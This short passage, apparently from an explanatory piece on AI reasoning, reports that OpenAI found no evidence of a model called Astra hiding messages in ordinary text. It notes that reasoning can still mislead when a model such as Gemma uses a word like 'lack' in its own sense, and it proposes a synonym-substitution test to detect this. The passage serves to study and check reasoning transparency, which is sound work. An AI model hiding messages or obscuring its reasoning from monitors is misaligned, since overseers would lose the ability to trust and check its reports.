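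OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary text. But reasoning can mislead a reader even without a hidden message, if the model uses a word in its own sense, as Gemma does with "lack". Researchers could test for this by replacing a suspicious word in the reasoning with a synonym and letting the model continue. If this changes the answer much more than replacing other words does, the model was probably using the word in its own sense.
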